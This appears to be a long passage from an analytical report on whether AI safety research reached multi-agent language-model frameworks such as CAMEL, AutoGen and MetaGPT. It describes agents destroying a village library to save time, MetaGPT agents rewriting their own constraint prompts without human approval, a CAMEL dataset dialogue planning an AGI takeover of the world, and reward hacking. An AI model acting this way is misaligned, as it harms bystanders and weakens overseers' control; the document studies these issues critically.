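Developers have also lost the BDI agent's explicit beliefs. Bădică and colleagues imagine telling a language model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use this in the current conversation, but its underlying knowledge doesn't change, so the next user who asks will get the old answer. A BDI agent would store the new fact where every later decision could use it and a developer could correct it. Some researchers now combine the two designs. ChatBDI, for example, uses a language model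 to update beliefs and select intentions but keeps the BDI structure around it so that people can follow the agent's reasons.

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) also recommend a combination in *Multi-Agent Systems*. They regard language-model systems as an extension of classical ones, which they say remain essential for reliable low-level control and mathematical guarantees. By "classical" they mostly mean the control of robots and similar machines, and agents that learn by trial and error, rather than message languages such as KQML. Their argument is therefore strongest for physical systems, but one of their topics, consensus, clearly shows what a guarantee involves.

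Suppose three temperature sensors stand in a row and read 18, 20 and 22 degrees. Each can communicate only with its immediate neighbours. In every round, each sensor adjusts its value by a third of its difference from each neighbour:

new value = old value + ⅓ × (sum of the differences from its neighbours)

After one round the values are about 18.7, 20 and 21.3. The distance of each outer value from 20 shrinks by a third each round, so all three approach 20, the average of the original readings. Mathematicians can prove that sensors arranged this way will approach their average whatever values they start with. Nobody has a comparable proof for language models that discuss a question until they agree. The proof for sensors also guarantees only agreement, not accuracy. If all three sensors read two degrees too high, they will agree on a temperature two degrees too high.

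### Which mechanisms were new?

The builders probably rediscovered message labels and the shared workspace. Both have close classical counterparts, but the papers give a different origin for each design. Some of these ideas may have reached the builders indirectly, since publish-subscribe was already common in ordinary software. The agent's loop of gathering context, acting and checking is also an old idea in a new form, but it usually lacks the BDI rule for when to give up a goal. CAMEL's cap of 40 messages, for example, ends a conversation whether or not the agents could still reach a solution.

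Microsoft deliberately reused the actor model in AutoGen, and LangChain did the same with Pregel. The actor model began in AI research, so an idea from that field did influence the design of a major framework. But CAMEL, MetaGPT and the first AutoGen all assign work without bidding, so the agents are not asked whether they can do a task or how much effort it would take.

A developer can now create a specialist agent by writing a paragraph, and agents that share no formal vocabulary can take on a job nobody anticipated. Neither ability has a real precedent in classical multi-agent research. Researchers in that field had tried for decades to get programs from different makers to interpret each other's messages, and language models achieved much of this without using the field's standards.

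The builders and their critics have since worked together. In 2024, Guohao Li, who led the CAMEL project, joined Emanuele La Malfa, Wooldridge and four others in proposing Agora, a system that lets language-model agents switch communication protocols as needed. Agents can use ordinary language to set up an exchange and handle errors, and structured messages for routine traffic. Bădică and colleagues consider Agora promising but at a very early stage, and warn that it may fail to win wide acceptance, as FIPA's standards did.

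## Which alignment ideas did reach the frameworks, and how?

One alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reached all the early frameworks because the language models they ran on had already been trained with it. In this method, people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Most other alignment ideas appeared as references in papers, and the builders seldom connected them to anything in their software.

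### A search of five papers

The search covers the papers that introduced CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen, and *AgentVerse* (2023), by Weize Chen and colleagues. In AgentVerse, a group of agents discusses a task and carries it out, an evaluator gives feedback, and the group's membership can change before it tries again. Anyone can repeat the search in four steps.

1. Look in each reference list for three works: ARCHES, under Critch; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, under Amodei; and "AI Safety via Debate", a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems, under Irving. All five lists are alphabetical, so this is quick.
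2. Mark any other work that is mainly about making AI systems do what people intend, about overseeing them, or about cooperative AI, a research programme from 2020 on helping AI systems and people to cooperate. Leave out works that merely have "alignment" in the title.
3. Find where the text cites each work, and note what claim the citation supports.
4. Look for a feature of the software that the builders connect with the cited work. If there isn't one, the citation counts as a mention.

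None of the five papers cites ARCHES or the debate proposal. Only the AutoGen paper cites *Concrete Problems*.

| Paper | Alignment works cited | What they support | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CAMEL* | 15, in a list of 137 entries | Definitions, and background on how chat models are trained | Mention, with some vocabulary |
| Wu and colleagues (AutoGen) | 2, in a list of 47 entries | A warning about autonomy, in an appendix | Mention |
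| *MetaGPT* | 1 | An example of agents producing training data | Mention |
| *AgentVerse* | None where it reports harmful behaviour | – | None shown |
| Qian and colleagues (ChatDev) | None where they discuss risks and limitations | – | None shown |

The counts depend on the second step. A stricter reader might leave out the two papers on cooperative AI, which would reduce CAMEL's total to 13.

*MetaGPT* cites one alignment work, Stable-Alignment by Ruibo Liu and colleagues, which uses agents for alignment rather than aligning agents. In Stable-Alignment, language-model agents interact in a simulated society until they reach a consensus on value judgments, and the results become training data. *MetaGPT* describes it in one sentence, among other multi-agent systems.

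Qian and colleagues mention safety once in their discussion of limitations, where they list it with functionality, robustness and user-friendliness as something future evaluations of generated software should consider. They seem to mean the safety of the finished program rather than whether anyone controlled the agents that wrote it.

### Fifteen references in CAMEL

*CAMEL* has a paragraph on AI alignment in its review of related work. Li's team describe alignment as a field that tries to keep AI systems to their designers' intended goals, interests and values, and they cite seven works for this. One is the paper by Andreas and Klein that uses "alignment" in a different sense. The others include an article by the philosopher Iason Gabriel on values and alignment, and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written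 principles. Li's team then call Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics the first attempt at alignment, and end by saying that their role-playing experiments probe the alignment of language models.

*CAMEL* uses alignment research more loosely in its introduction. It claims that the way agents collaborate or compete is important to the success of AI systems, and supports this by citing Asimov again, two papers on cooperative AI, and four on training or checking language models. One of the four, by William Saunders and colleagues, is about models that write critiques to help human evaluators. CAMEL's optional critic is an obvious counterpart to these models, but the paper cites nobody when it introduces the critic. It says only that the critic makes the conversation more controllable and lets the agents search among several options.

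*CAMEL* also cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed in 2016 as a game between a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to work out what the person wants from her actions, so it has a reason to watch her and, if it can, to ask her questions.

Asking can be the best move. Suppose an assistant has to calculate the ages of a sports club's members. It assigns a 60% probability to the manager wanting their ages today and 40% to her wanting their ages on 31 August. The right list is worth 10 points to both of them, and the wrong list is worth nothing. Asking her a question uses one point's worth of her time.

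- Guess the more likely meaning: 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.
- Ask first: 10 − 1 = 9 points.

The assistant should therefore ask, and would be right to do so as long as a question cost less than four points.

CAMEL does almost the opposite. The person leaves once the conversation starts, and the assistant's prompt for programming tasks forbids it from asking questions. Li's team cite the 2016 paper only as an example of communication in a cooperative setting, alongside a challenge based on the card game Hanabi and a system in which one model questions another about pictures. A designer who had built on the 2016 paper would probably have kept the person available to answer questions.

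The influence of cooperative AI is easier to trace. Li's team cite "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, in several places. They also describe their own observations, such as agents swapping roles or thanking each other forever, as lessons about cooperative AI. They took the field's name and some of its vocabulary, but they don't say that any of its open problems led them to a particular rule or prompt.

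The best candidate for an alignment idea that changed the software is a line in the assistant's prompt. It tells the assistant to decline honestly, and explain why, when it cannot carry out an instruction for physical, moral or legal reasons or because it lacks the ability. Li's team say this stops the agent from producing harmful, false, illegal or misleading information. Their paragraph on alignment lists similar things that researchers try to discourage, so the prompt line and that paragraph may well be connected. However, they cite no source for the line, and anyone who had used ChatGPT could have thought of it, because OpenAI's chat models already refused some requests.

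### A dataset about taking over the world

Li's team also released a set of conversations called Misalignment, which they say simulates possible malicious uses. An appendix to *CAMEL* prints one that starts from the idea "Take control of the world". The roles are a hacker and an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The task specifier turns the idea into a plan to shut down the major powers' communication systems so that the AGI can take over in the confusion.

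The AI user, playing the AGI, gives nine instructions, and the hacker never refuses one. The appendix doesn't print the agents' prompts with the conversation, so readers can't tell whether the line about declining instructions was missing or had no effect. The hacker's advice is very general. To keep the AGI in power, for example, the hacker suggests good public relations and competitive salaries for talented staff. The conversation is evidence that the model would go along with the plan, but not that it could carry it out.

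Near the end, the AI user asks for a plan to make the AGI's rule ethical and aligned with humanity's best interests. The hacker proposes an independent oversight board and public consultations. The conversation reaches the model's limit on text length while the hacker is describing another plan, on transparent decisions.

"Misalignment" is a questionable name for this. Both agents did what the person who set the task had asked, so they were aligned with that person. Safety researchers usually call this misuse, because the harm would have come from the request. A misaligned team would have pursued something else after receiving a harmless request.

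Li's team also use "alignment" in a third sense. They list problems such as role flipping and empty promises, then introduce role-playing as a way to align models with human intentions. They add that it is hard to write prompts that make agents act in alignment with "our intentions". These intentions are mostly that the agents stay in their roles and finish the task. This use fits the ordinary definition of alignment, but it covers much less than the literature they cite.

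### A warning in AutoGen's appendix

Wu and colleagues cite only two alignment works, both in an appendix on future work, where they warn that a high level of autonomy can be risky, especially in high-risk applications. The two works are *Concrete Problems* and a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, "The First Law of Robotics", which is about how a software agent could avoid doing harm while it pursues a goal.

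Wu and colleagues conclude that fail-safes against exploitation and against failures that spread through a system "will become important", as will effective human oversight and ways to reduce reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. For example, a coder might pass its test by printing 25 for every club member.

Wu and colleagues put the warning in the future tense, although it follows a description of finished software. AutoGen already had features that help with oversight, including the setting for human input, the cap on automatic replies and the Safeguard that checks code. If they had built any of these in response to *Concrete Problems*, the warning would have been a natural place to say so. They mention the user proxy there, but only to add that developers still have to decide how much human involvement is appropriate.

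The AutoGen paper cites two papers on that question from research on how people use computers, one by Eric Horvitz from 1999 and one by Saleema Amershi and colleagues from 2019. Horvitz's paper describes programs that share control with their users and weigh the expected benefit of acting, asking and doing nothing, much like the calculation about the club members' ages. AutoGen doesn't include such a calculation, so the developer decides in advance when the program will ask for input.

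This research probably influenced AutoGen more than the alignment papers did. The AutoGen team thank Horvitz and Amershi, among others, for discussions and feedback, and Weld co-wrote both the 1994 and 2019 papers. Horvitz had also written a 2021 article with Dafoe on cooperative AI, which *CAMEL* cites but the AutoGen paper does not. The AutoGen team could therefore have learned about that programme from Horvitz, but the acknowledgements don't record what he told them.

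The Safeguard's origin is easier to trace. It is part of AutoGen's version of OptiGuide, the supply-chain application. Beibin Li, the first author of the OptiGuide paper, also co-wrote the AutoGen paper. The Safeguard is more likely to have come from a co-author's existing application than from a list of safety problems cited in an appendix.

Wu and colleagues also showed the value of a fail-safe with a chess program in which a board agent checks each move and rejects illegal ones. They then removed the board agent and only told the players to make sure that all moves were legal. Illegal moves disrupted the game, so the rule worked better when the program enforced it. They describe the board agent as a way to protect the integrity of the game and cite no safety research for it.

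One passage in the appendix closely resembles ARCHES. Wu and colleagues worry that large groups of agents could end up in "incomprehensible, unintelligible chatter", and they cite a 2017 paper by Mike Lewis and colleagues. Critch and Krueger cite the same paper in Direction 14, on keeping machine messages readable. Lewis and colleagues had trained programs to negotiate in English and found that they could drift away from human language unless the training prevented it. Both teams evidently drew the same lesson from this result, so the AutoGen team need not have read ARCHES to write the passage.

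The same passage calls for tools to track and debug what agents do. Microsoft later provided such tools in AutoGen 0.4, but said that users had asked for them. The appendix shows that the team had seen the need a year earlier and discussed it alongside safety, but it doesn't show which reason persuaded Microsoft to build the tools.

The paper's ethics statement gives developers most of the responsibility. It warns that agents running code could make risky changes, such as installing software packages, and tells developers to add appropriate safeguards. *MetaGPT* likewise makes human engineers responsible for the outcome. Critch and Krueger also wanted people to remain responsible, but treated that as a reason to study what those people would need in order to understand and control the systems.

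### Problems the builders found for themselves

AgentVerse describes a safety problem that Chen's team found without looking for one. The team put groups of agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and make things from them, and asked the groups to make items such as paper, books and bookshelves. The team looked for behaviour that emerged in the groups and described three kinds.

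Agents volunteered to help. When Alice planned to collect all the sugar cane for making paper while Bob waited, Bob suggested that they both collect it. Agents also conformed to the group. Charlie began making things nobody needed, but returned to the task after Alice and Bob criticised him. Occasionally, though, an agent would attack other agents or destroy an entire village library to save the time of gathering materials.

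*Concrete Problems* calls what happened to the library a negative side effect, meaning harm to something that the goal doesn't mention. An agent that has to make a bookshelf gains nothing by leaving the library intact, unless someone has told it that the library matters. Weld and Etzioni had discussed the same problem in 1994 and suggested letting people specify what an agent must not disturb, or must put back afterwards.

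*AgentVerse* cites psychologists on volunteering and conformity, but nobody on destructive behaviour. It says this behaviour could be dangerous when agents work with people, and calls strategies to prevent it "a critical area for future research". Alignment researchers had been working on the problem for years, but Chen's team rediscovered it without linking it to that work. The paper gives only a couple of examples of the behaviour and does not report how often it occurred, so a reader cannot compare frameworks or judge whether a remedy helps.

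In the basic MetaGPT system, the agents learn nothing from one project to the next. An appendix to the paper describes an experimental remedy. Safety researchers have worried about the idea behind it for decades, but Hong's team present it only as an improvement.

1. During a project, each agent summarises the feedback it receives when others hand over their work.
2. The framework keeps the summary in long-term memory.
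3. Before the next project, each agent reads the feedback and rewrites its own "constraint prompt", the part of its instructions that limits how it does its job.

Hong's team relate this to recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. They credit the idea to a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good is well known among safety researchers for arguing that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The appendix cites him for self-improvement but omits the condition about control. It then discusses work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of *MetaGPT*, on self-modifying programs.

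MetaGPT's mechanism is much more limited than Good's machine. It edits only a few paragraphs of text and can't change the format of the documents or the underlying model. But those paragraphs consist of constraints, and the procedure doesn't require a person to approve the new version. If feedback from the other agents says that the tester keeps delaying projects, the tester might relax its own instruction to reject any program that fails a check. The team would then finish sooner, and the owner might not find out why.

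### Human feedback arrived with the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to teach a machine a goal that people can recognise but find hard to write down. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues applied it to video games and simulated robots in 2017. Christiano and Amodei had also helped write *Concrete Problems* the year before. OpenAI later used the method on language models, including InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

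For a language model, the method has three main steps. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score each answer in a way that predicts these choices. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that get high scores.

The usual formula for the second step turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B has *r*(B), then:

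probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is about 82%. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers in place of people, and it can score far more than they could read. In the last step, developers usually add a penalty that stops the language model from changing too much. Otherwise, it might produce odd text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

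The frameworks depended on models trained to follow instructions. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to an instruction with more instructions, and CAMEL's procedure requires one model to write an instruction and the other to carry it out. Wu and colleagues also cite chat models' ability to take in feedback as a reason agents can cooperate through conversation. Human feedback was an important part of the training behind these abilities, though developers also trained models on examples of good answers.

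By the standard of uptake set out earlier, this is an influence on design, because without models that follow instructions the builders would have had to make something else. The citation search almost misses it. *CAMEL* cites both Christiano's paper and InstructGPT, and explains that language models may not align with what users intend, but the AutoGen and MetaGPT papers cite neither. A developer could benefit from the method without having heard of it, because OpenAI had already used it to train the model it supplied.

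The training's original purpose survived in part, since models became better at doing what the person typing wanted. In a multi-agent framework, however, an agent's messages often come from another agent. CAMEL's assistant treats the AI user's instructions much as it would a person's, although the AI user is a copy of the same model and may have misinterpreted what the person wanted. The training makes the assistant follow whoever gives the instructions, but it doesn't give the assistant a way to check them with the person who started the task.

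Even CAMEL's endless exchanges of thanks may partly come from this training. People tend to prefer polite answers. Politeness does no harm when a person can close the window, but when two polite programs talk to each other, nothing prompts either one to stop. Li's team don't investigate the cause, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Debate without a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check themselves. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case. Irving and his colleagues hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so honest argument would win.

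Suppose one system reports to the club manager that its ages for all 400 members are correct, but she doesn't have time to check them. A second system, which is rewarded for finding mistakes, flags the age of member 217 as wrong. She then has to check only one date of birth to see whether the second system is right. The method fails if the second system misses the mistake, or if both systems have an incentive not to report it.

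In 2023, two research groups published methods called multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss a problem in a fixed order. Wu and colleagues describe the method by Yilun Du and colleagues as a way to make language models more factual and better at reasoning, and the one by Tian Liang and colleagues as a way to encourage divergent thinking. They also point out that neither method involves a person. In the version of Liang's method that Wu's group tested, one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a third moderates.

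These methods have the form of the 2018 proposal but a different aim. Irving and his colleagues wanted to help a person reach a sound judgment, so the person was essential. If the aim is a higher test score, a person only slows the procedure down. The other framework builders also valued debate for improving performance. *MetaGPT* cites Du's paper among works that improve problem-solving through discussion. *AgentVerse* cites it and another 2023 paper, *ChatEval*, for better performance on reasoning tasks. *ChatEval*'s title, however, describes debate as a way to build better evaluators, which is closer to the original purpose.

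The framework papers credit the 2023 work and never cite the 2018 proposal, so they give no evidence that debate reached them from alignment research. People have also argued before judges for thousands of years, so several researchers could easily have had the idea independently.

The change of aim also meant that debate was compared with different systems. Wu and colleagues ran several systems three times on each of two hard mathematics problems. The debating agents got all six answers wrong, and calculation errors caused the failures on the first problem. AutoGen's two agents, one of which could run code, got five right. In a separate test on 120 problems, debate did worse than GPT-4 alone, so the team left it out of their comparison on the full set of 5,000.

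Six attempts and one mathematics test are not enough to dismiss debate as a way to improve accuracy, and this version had no calculator. But a developer who saw these results and only wanted correct answers would sensibly choose the agent that could run code. The results are much weaker evidence about the method Irving and his colleagues had in mind, because no person judged the arguments and nobody measured whether they would have helped a person spot a wrong answer.

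## Why did the ARCHES directions not reach the builders?

None of the five framework papers cites ARCHES, although *CAMEL* and the AutoGen paper each cite another research agenda. The teams did not explain why, so their reasons can only be inferred from what they did use and from how ARCHES fared among the readers Critch and Krueger wrote it for.

### The readers ARCHES did find

People who already worried about AI risk were discussing ARCHES within months. An October 2020 blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, took up ARCHES's distinction between ordinary safety and existential safety. The blogger argued that even if engineers made self-driving cars safe and solved most similar problems, humanity might still die out from the unforeseen side effects of many AI systems interacting.

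A thread titled *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* on LessWrong, an online forum where many of these readers meet, gives some idea of which parts they noticed. The Alignment Newsletter had recommended ARCHES with a summary that did not go into the research directions. The summary's author explained in the thread that including them would have made it too long, and that the introduction and the categories seemed more important. Someone who knew ARCHES only from the newsletter would therefore have learned its categories but none of its eight research directions for one person with several AI systems. One commenter noted the length of ARCHES and hoped somebody would pick out key quotations. Another had enjoyed the section on "AI pollution", about how people could lose control of AI development.

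Critch soon concentrated on other cases. In his November 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he scored ten areas of AI research and labelled each with the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems it applies to. None of the ten has the label single/multi, which is one of his six labels. He didn't claim to cover all of AI, but he considered only topics on which groups of researchers were already publishing. The gap therefore suggests that the single/multi directions had no established research field. The nearest was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, but he classed it as involving no humans.

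In his Future of Life Institute interview two months earlier, Critch had treated the single/multi case as a stage on the way to a harder one. He called getting several systems to cooperate for one person "tricky", and said that once researchers had managed it, they would face many people with many systems, who might not agree on what counted as success. His next post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells stories in which AI technology wipes out humanity and no single person, institution or machine is the cause. He addressed it to researchers and institutions that think about existential risk.

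Some of those researchers disagreed with his priorities. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and debate, replied in the comments on the November post. He argued that if researchers could align one system with one person, they could use the same methods to align a system with a company or a government, and that systems representing different people could interact in markets and democracies. He asked which remaining dangers technical research could reduce. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant would not automatically make society healthier, and that AI systems also needed a structure that let them fit into society safely. He added that enthusiasts for existential safety seemed to misunderstand this view.

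The disagreement was still visible four years later, when AutoGen and MetaGPT had been out for a year. In *The need for multi-agent experiments*, Soto (2024) urged safety researchers to run experiments that approximate many AI systems at work across a whole society. He described this as his "most prominent delta [difference] with the average AI Safety researcher".

Interest has grown since. *Expert Survey* (2025) includes multi-agent interactions among its research areas. One of its examples is a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on programs that can read each other's code. That subject corresponds to Direction 12 in the single/single group of ARCHES. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a study of multi-agent risks, said that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged, but that large numbers of advanced agents were expected to be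 interacting soon.

Even safety researchers, then, rarely took up the single/multi directions. An explanation that applies only to software builders, such as commercial pressure, is therefore incomplete.

### What Critch expected companies to do anyway

In the November post, Critch also scored how neglected each area had been in 2015, was in 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030, with 10 as the most neglected. He called the scores entirely subjective. These are five of the ten areas.

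| Research area | Help to existential safety | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The scores are based on commercial incentives. Companies can't sell a product that doesn't do what the customer wants, so Critch expected them to work on preference learning without encouragement. He told his interviewer that transparency would become profitable but wasn't yet, because no company was beating its rivals with better ways to see inside its systems. He expected hard, unprofitable problems to stay neglected, especially those for which several parties share responsibility. His example was a language model that OpenAI sells as a service to summarise Microsoft's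 customer emails, where the customers, Microsoft and OpenAI are each partly responsible if the summaries are wrong.

The frameworks fit this forecast fairly well. They all used models trained with preference learning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Microsoft and LangChain gave developers ways to follow what their agents were doing because customers needed such tools, although recording which agent wrote what is far easier than explaining a model's internal reasoning. *AgentVerse*, in which agents destroyed a library, left the problem of side effects to future work. Responsibility did fall between parties, since the framework papers passed it to the developers using the software.

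Critch was only half right in expecting companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Companies did deploy teams of agents, but they used prompts to coordinate them instead.

Critch wanted researchers to anticipate what the public and governments would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years, and to publish the beginnings of a solution. He did not expect agendas to work by persuading developers directly. A company can plausibly call a demand unreasonable when the method for meeting it is ten years from discovery, but this is harder once the method exists and a regulator can insist on it. CAMEL appeared less than three years after ARCHES, which was too soon to expect the directions to have reached it under this plan.

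### Six explanations

The plan accounts for the pace of uptake, but it doesn't explain why the builders found and used other work instead. Six explanations are plausible, and each implies something that could turn out to be false.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Timing: ARCHES came before prompted language models | Builders should have ignored other work of the same age, and taken up the proposals that suit any kind of agent |
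| Audience: it was addressed to people concerned about extinction | Builders should have cited agendas that can be read without that concern |
| Form: it offered no code, benchmark or interface | Builders should have passed over other agendas without code, and used research that came with it |
| A different problem: builders assume that all the agents share one user's goal | The single/multi part of ARCHES should assume something else |
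| Incentives: builders want speed, users and high scores | Safeguards should appear where they also help with these, and be missing where they only cost something |
| A shared source: ARCHES and the frameworks both copied human companies | The two should resemble each other mainly where companies offer a model |

### Agents that nobody trained together

In 2020, researchers who wanted a team of AI agents usually trained the agents themselves. Several of the remedies in ARCHES depend on training. Critch and Krueger's penalty for unreadable messages, for example, has to be applied while an agent is being trained. Li's team only wrote instructions for a model that OpenAI had already trained, so they could ask an agent to write clearly but couldn't penalize it if it didn't.

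The history of multi-agent reinforcement learning supports this explanation. Unlike ARCHES, that field had working programs and shared test problems, including the Hanabi challenge that *CAMEL* cites, but its methods still had trouble carrying over to language models. In 2025, *Expert Survey* still treated applying the field's insights to language models as future work. A year later, Casper and Mindermann reported progress in the field on avoiding miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but wrote that its techniques "have yet to be translated to frontier AI systems". They were discussing agents that may act for people with different interests, which is a broader category than teams that serve one person. Still, their remark shows that code and benchmarks weren't enough to bring the field's research to language-model agents.

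But several single/multi directions could have been written into a prompt. Without training anything, a developer can tell an agent to report to a person in plain language, or to pass a question upwards when an instruction is unclear. Li's team instead forbade questions in programming tasks. The builders were also willing to draw on older work. *CAMEL* cites "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which Dafoe and colleagues published in 2020, the same year as ARCHES and before anyone had built such frameworks. *MetaGPT* traces the idea of self-improvement to 1965.

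Timing can therefore explain why the frameworks lack the parts of ARCHES that rely on training, but not why they lack the other parts or why the papers don't mention ARCHES.

### Extinction on every page

In the interview, Critch proposed an informal test for research agendas, which was whether a page taken at random could be read as advice on building a good film recommender or personal assistant. He thought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* passed, as did even a 2014 agenda called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". He meant this as praise, because documents that pass fit easily into ordinary research. He and Krueger had written ARCHES to fail the test.

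Both of the agendas that the framework papers cite are easy to mention in a paper about a new tool. *AutoGen* cites *Concrete Problems* to support a general warning about autonomy. *CAMEL* introduces cooperative AI as a way to gain efficiency, make better decisions and solve problems too complex for one agent, and adds that it raises technical, ethical and social challenges. It would be much harder to work in a reference to ARCHES, a report on human extinction. Two agendas are a small sample, though, and both may have been cited because they were well known or by chance.

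In their preface, Critch and Krueger list possible reasons why researchers had written so little about existential risk in technical terms. Computer scientists did not usually write in their publications about the possible harms of their work. When research was relevant to both extinction and smaller problems, they tended to explain its relevance in terms of the smaller problems. The subject had also first become popular as science fiction, which deterred some academics.

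The last of these reasons does not fit CAMEL. Li's team cited Asimov, quoted a science-fiction film, and hoped other researchers would use their library to study AI alignment and ethics, so it seems unlikely that they read ARCHES and found the topic embarrassing. They more likely never came across it, or saw only the title and didn't think it was relevant to their work.

The *CAMEL* team did know other work by researchers around Critch. *CAMEL* cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell, whose centre at Berkeley employed Critch, proposed with three other researchers. The cooperative AI programme was also more visible, since Dafoe, Horvitz and others had presented it in 2021 in *Nature*, which scientists in every field read.

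A developer who did open ARCHES would have had to search for the relevant part. The section on one person with many AI systems begins on page 62, after long discussions of human extinction, and Critch and Krueger deliberately did not rank their directions. They also stated near the beginning that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose an existential risk. A developer preparing to release a library could reasonably have concluded that the report was about more advanced systems.

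Economists have a related explanation for why organisations overlook useful research. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge and use it, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what its people already know. The frameworks' documented sources are consistent with this, since most were close to the teams' own work.

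However, the AutoGen team did not cite the *Nature* article, even though it had talked to Horvitz. A team may know an expert in a field and still see no use for that field in its software.

### Would code have helped?

ARCHES contains no code that builders could have put in a software library. A team that liked one of its directions would have had to begin with research, often on questions to which Critch and Krueger had no answer. Qian's group, which built ChatDev, had a far easier time with CAMEL, because Li's team had released its library with examples of well-crafted prompts that the group could adapt directly.

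The builders' citations count against this explanation, because they include *Concrete Problems* and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", and neither is software. Builders cited such essays to define a term or acknowledge a danger.

The availability of working code better explains the design of the software. LangGraph's algorithm had already run on Google's computers, programmers had been building systems out of actors for decades, and builders got the results of training on human feedback in a finished model. The two agendas that the builders cited cannot be shown to have changed any feature. But working code wasn't enough for an idea to be adopted, since classical agent researchers also had software and the frameworks didn't use their message standards.

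Builders could also adopt an idea that didn't come with code. MetaGPT's standard operating procedures came from human workplaces, and Hong's team could turn them into software because most programmers know roughly what a product manager does and what a requirements document is for. Few have a comparable picture of "purpose inheritance". Perhaps an idea needs to be clear enough for a small team to build it in a few weeks, and existing code is only the most convenient way to make it that clear.

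### The same assumption about goals

Li's team chose to study agents that "share common interests", and told each agent in its prompt that it shares an interest with the other in completing the task. If ARCHES were about agents with conflicting goals, the builders would have had good reason to think it irrelevant.

But the Dec-POMDP, the formal model that Critch and Krueger recommend for a team, makes the same assumption, so ARCHES covers the builders' problem.

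The two use the assumption differently. In the model, a researcher can use the common reward to measure how much a team loses through poor communication. In CAMEL, the assumption is a sentence in the agents' prompts, and nothing in the program checks whether they act on it.

Li's team also wanted the work to continue "with minimal human supervision", whereas Critch and Krueger wanted a person to be able to supervise more. This conflict may have shaped CAMEL, but it explains less about AutoGen and LangGraph, which both let developers build in human approval.

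### What builders had a reason to add

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how developers decide that a product is ready. Critch thought reliability mattered so much that one could almost ignore everything else. If a team releases its product once reliability reaches 7 out of 10, a new method for making agents reliable might bring the release forward by six months, but the released product would still be a 7 for reliability.

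Christiano found it more plausible that teams weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a team releases a product once its reliability and speed scores add up to 12. Without the new method, the product scores 6 on each. If the method raises reliability to 8, the team can accept a speed of 4, and customers get a slower but more reliable product. ChatDev is closer to this case, because it was slower than GPT-Engineer but wrote programs that scored better. However, its builders were publishing a research prototype and had no customers to lose.

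In both versions, the team cares about the reliability that its own users notice but doesn't consider harm to other people. Critch compared this with pollution. Alice drives to work because she gains a lot from it, while the harm is spread across so many people that her own share is negligible.

He also worked out how demanding safety becomes on the scale of a society. If people and machines carry out some operation a million times, and a single failure would be a disaster, then each operation has to be safe with a probability *p* such that

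*p*¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.55

for the chance of avoiding disaster to be even 55%. This gives a *p* of about 99.99994%. Most developers would be delighted with a program that failed once in ten thousand runs, and their customers might never see it fail. A million runs of that program would produce about a hundred failures. Nobody who buys a framework has much reason to pay for the difference.

The features of the frameworks mostly fit this explanation. LangGraph's pause for human approval came partly from crash recovery. The builders included neither a human judge for debates nor a person to approve MetaGPT's rewritten constraints, either of which would only have slowed the work down. One exception is CAMEL, where Li's team included a line telling the assistant to refuse instructions for moral or legal reasons, even though it could only lower the share of tasks completed.

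Incentives don't explain the missing citation, however. A reference takes up one line and doesn't slow the software, and *CAMEL*'s long bibliography already includes many entries that don't support any feature.

### Two copies of the same company

Critch explained delegation in the interview by describing a board of directors that delegates through a chief executive to the staff. Hong's team described a software company with a product manager and an architect. Anyone who uses a company as a model will arrive at divided tasks, written reports and people who check other people's work. If both sides did this, their ideas would be similar even if neither had read the other, and the builders would have had nothing to gain from the version in ARCHES.

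The frameworks resemble ARCHES mostly where ARCHES describes something companies also do. LangChain's supervisors of supervisors look like ARCHES's reporting hierarchy, and MetaGPT's documents serve some of the same purposes as the reports in ARCHES. The frameworks have nothing like the Dec-POMDP, or an agent that reasons about which of many copies it might be, and no company has an employee who faces that question. Purpose inheritance is a partial exception, because subsidiaries provide a model for it, but the builders did not adopt the idea.

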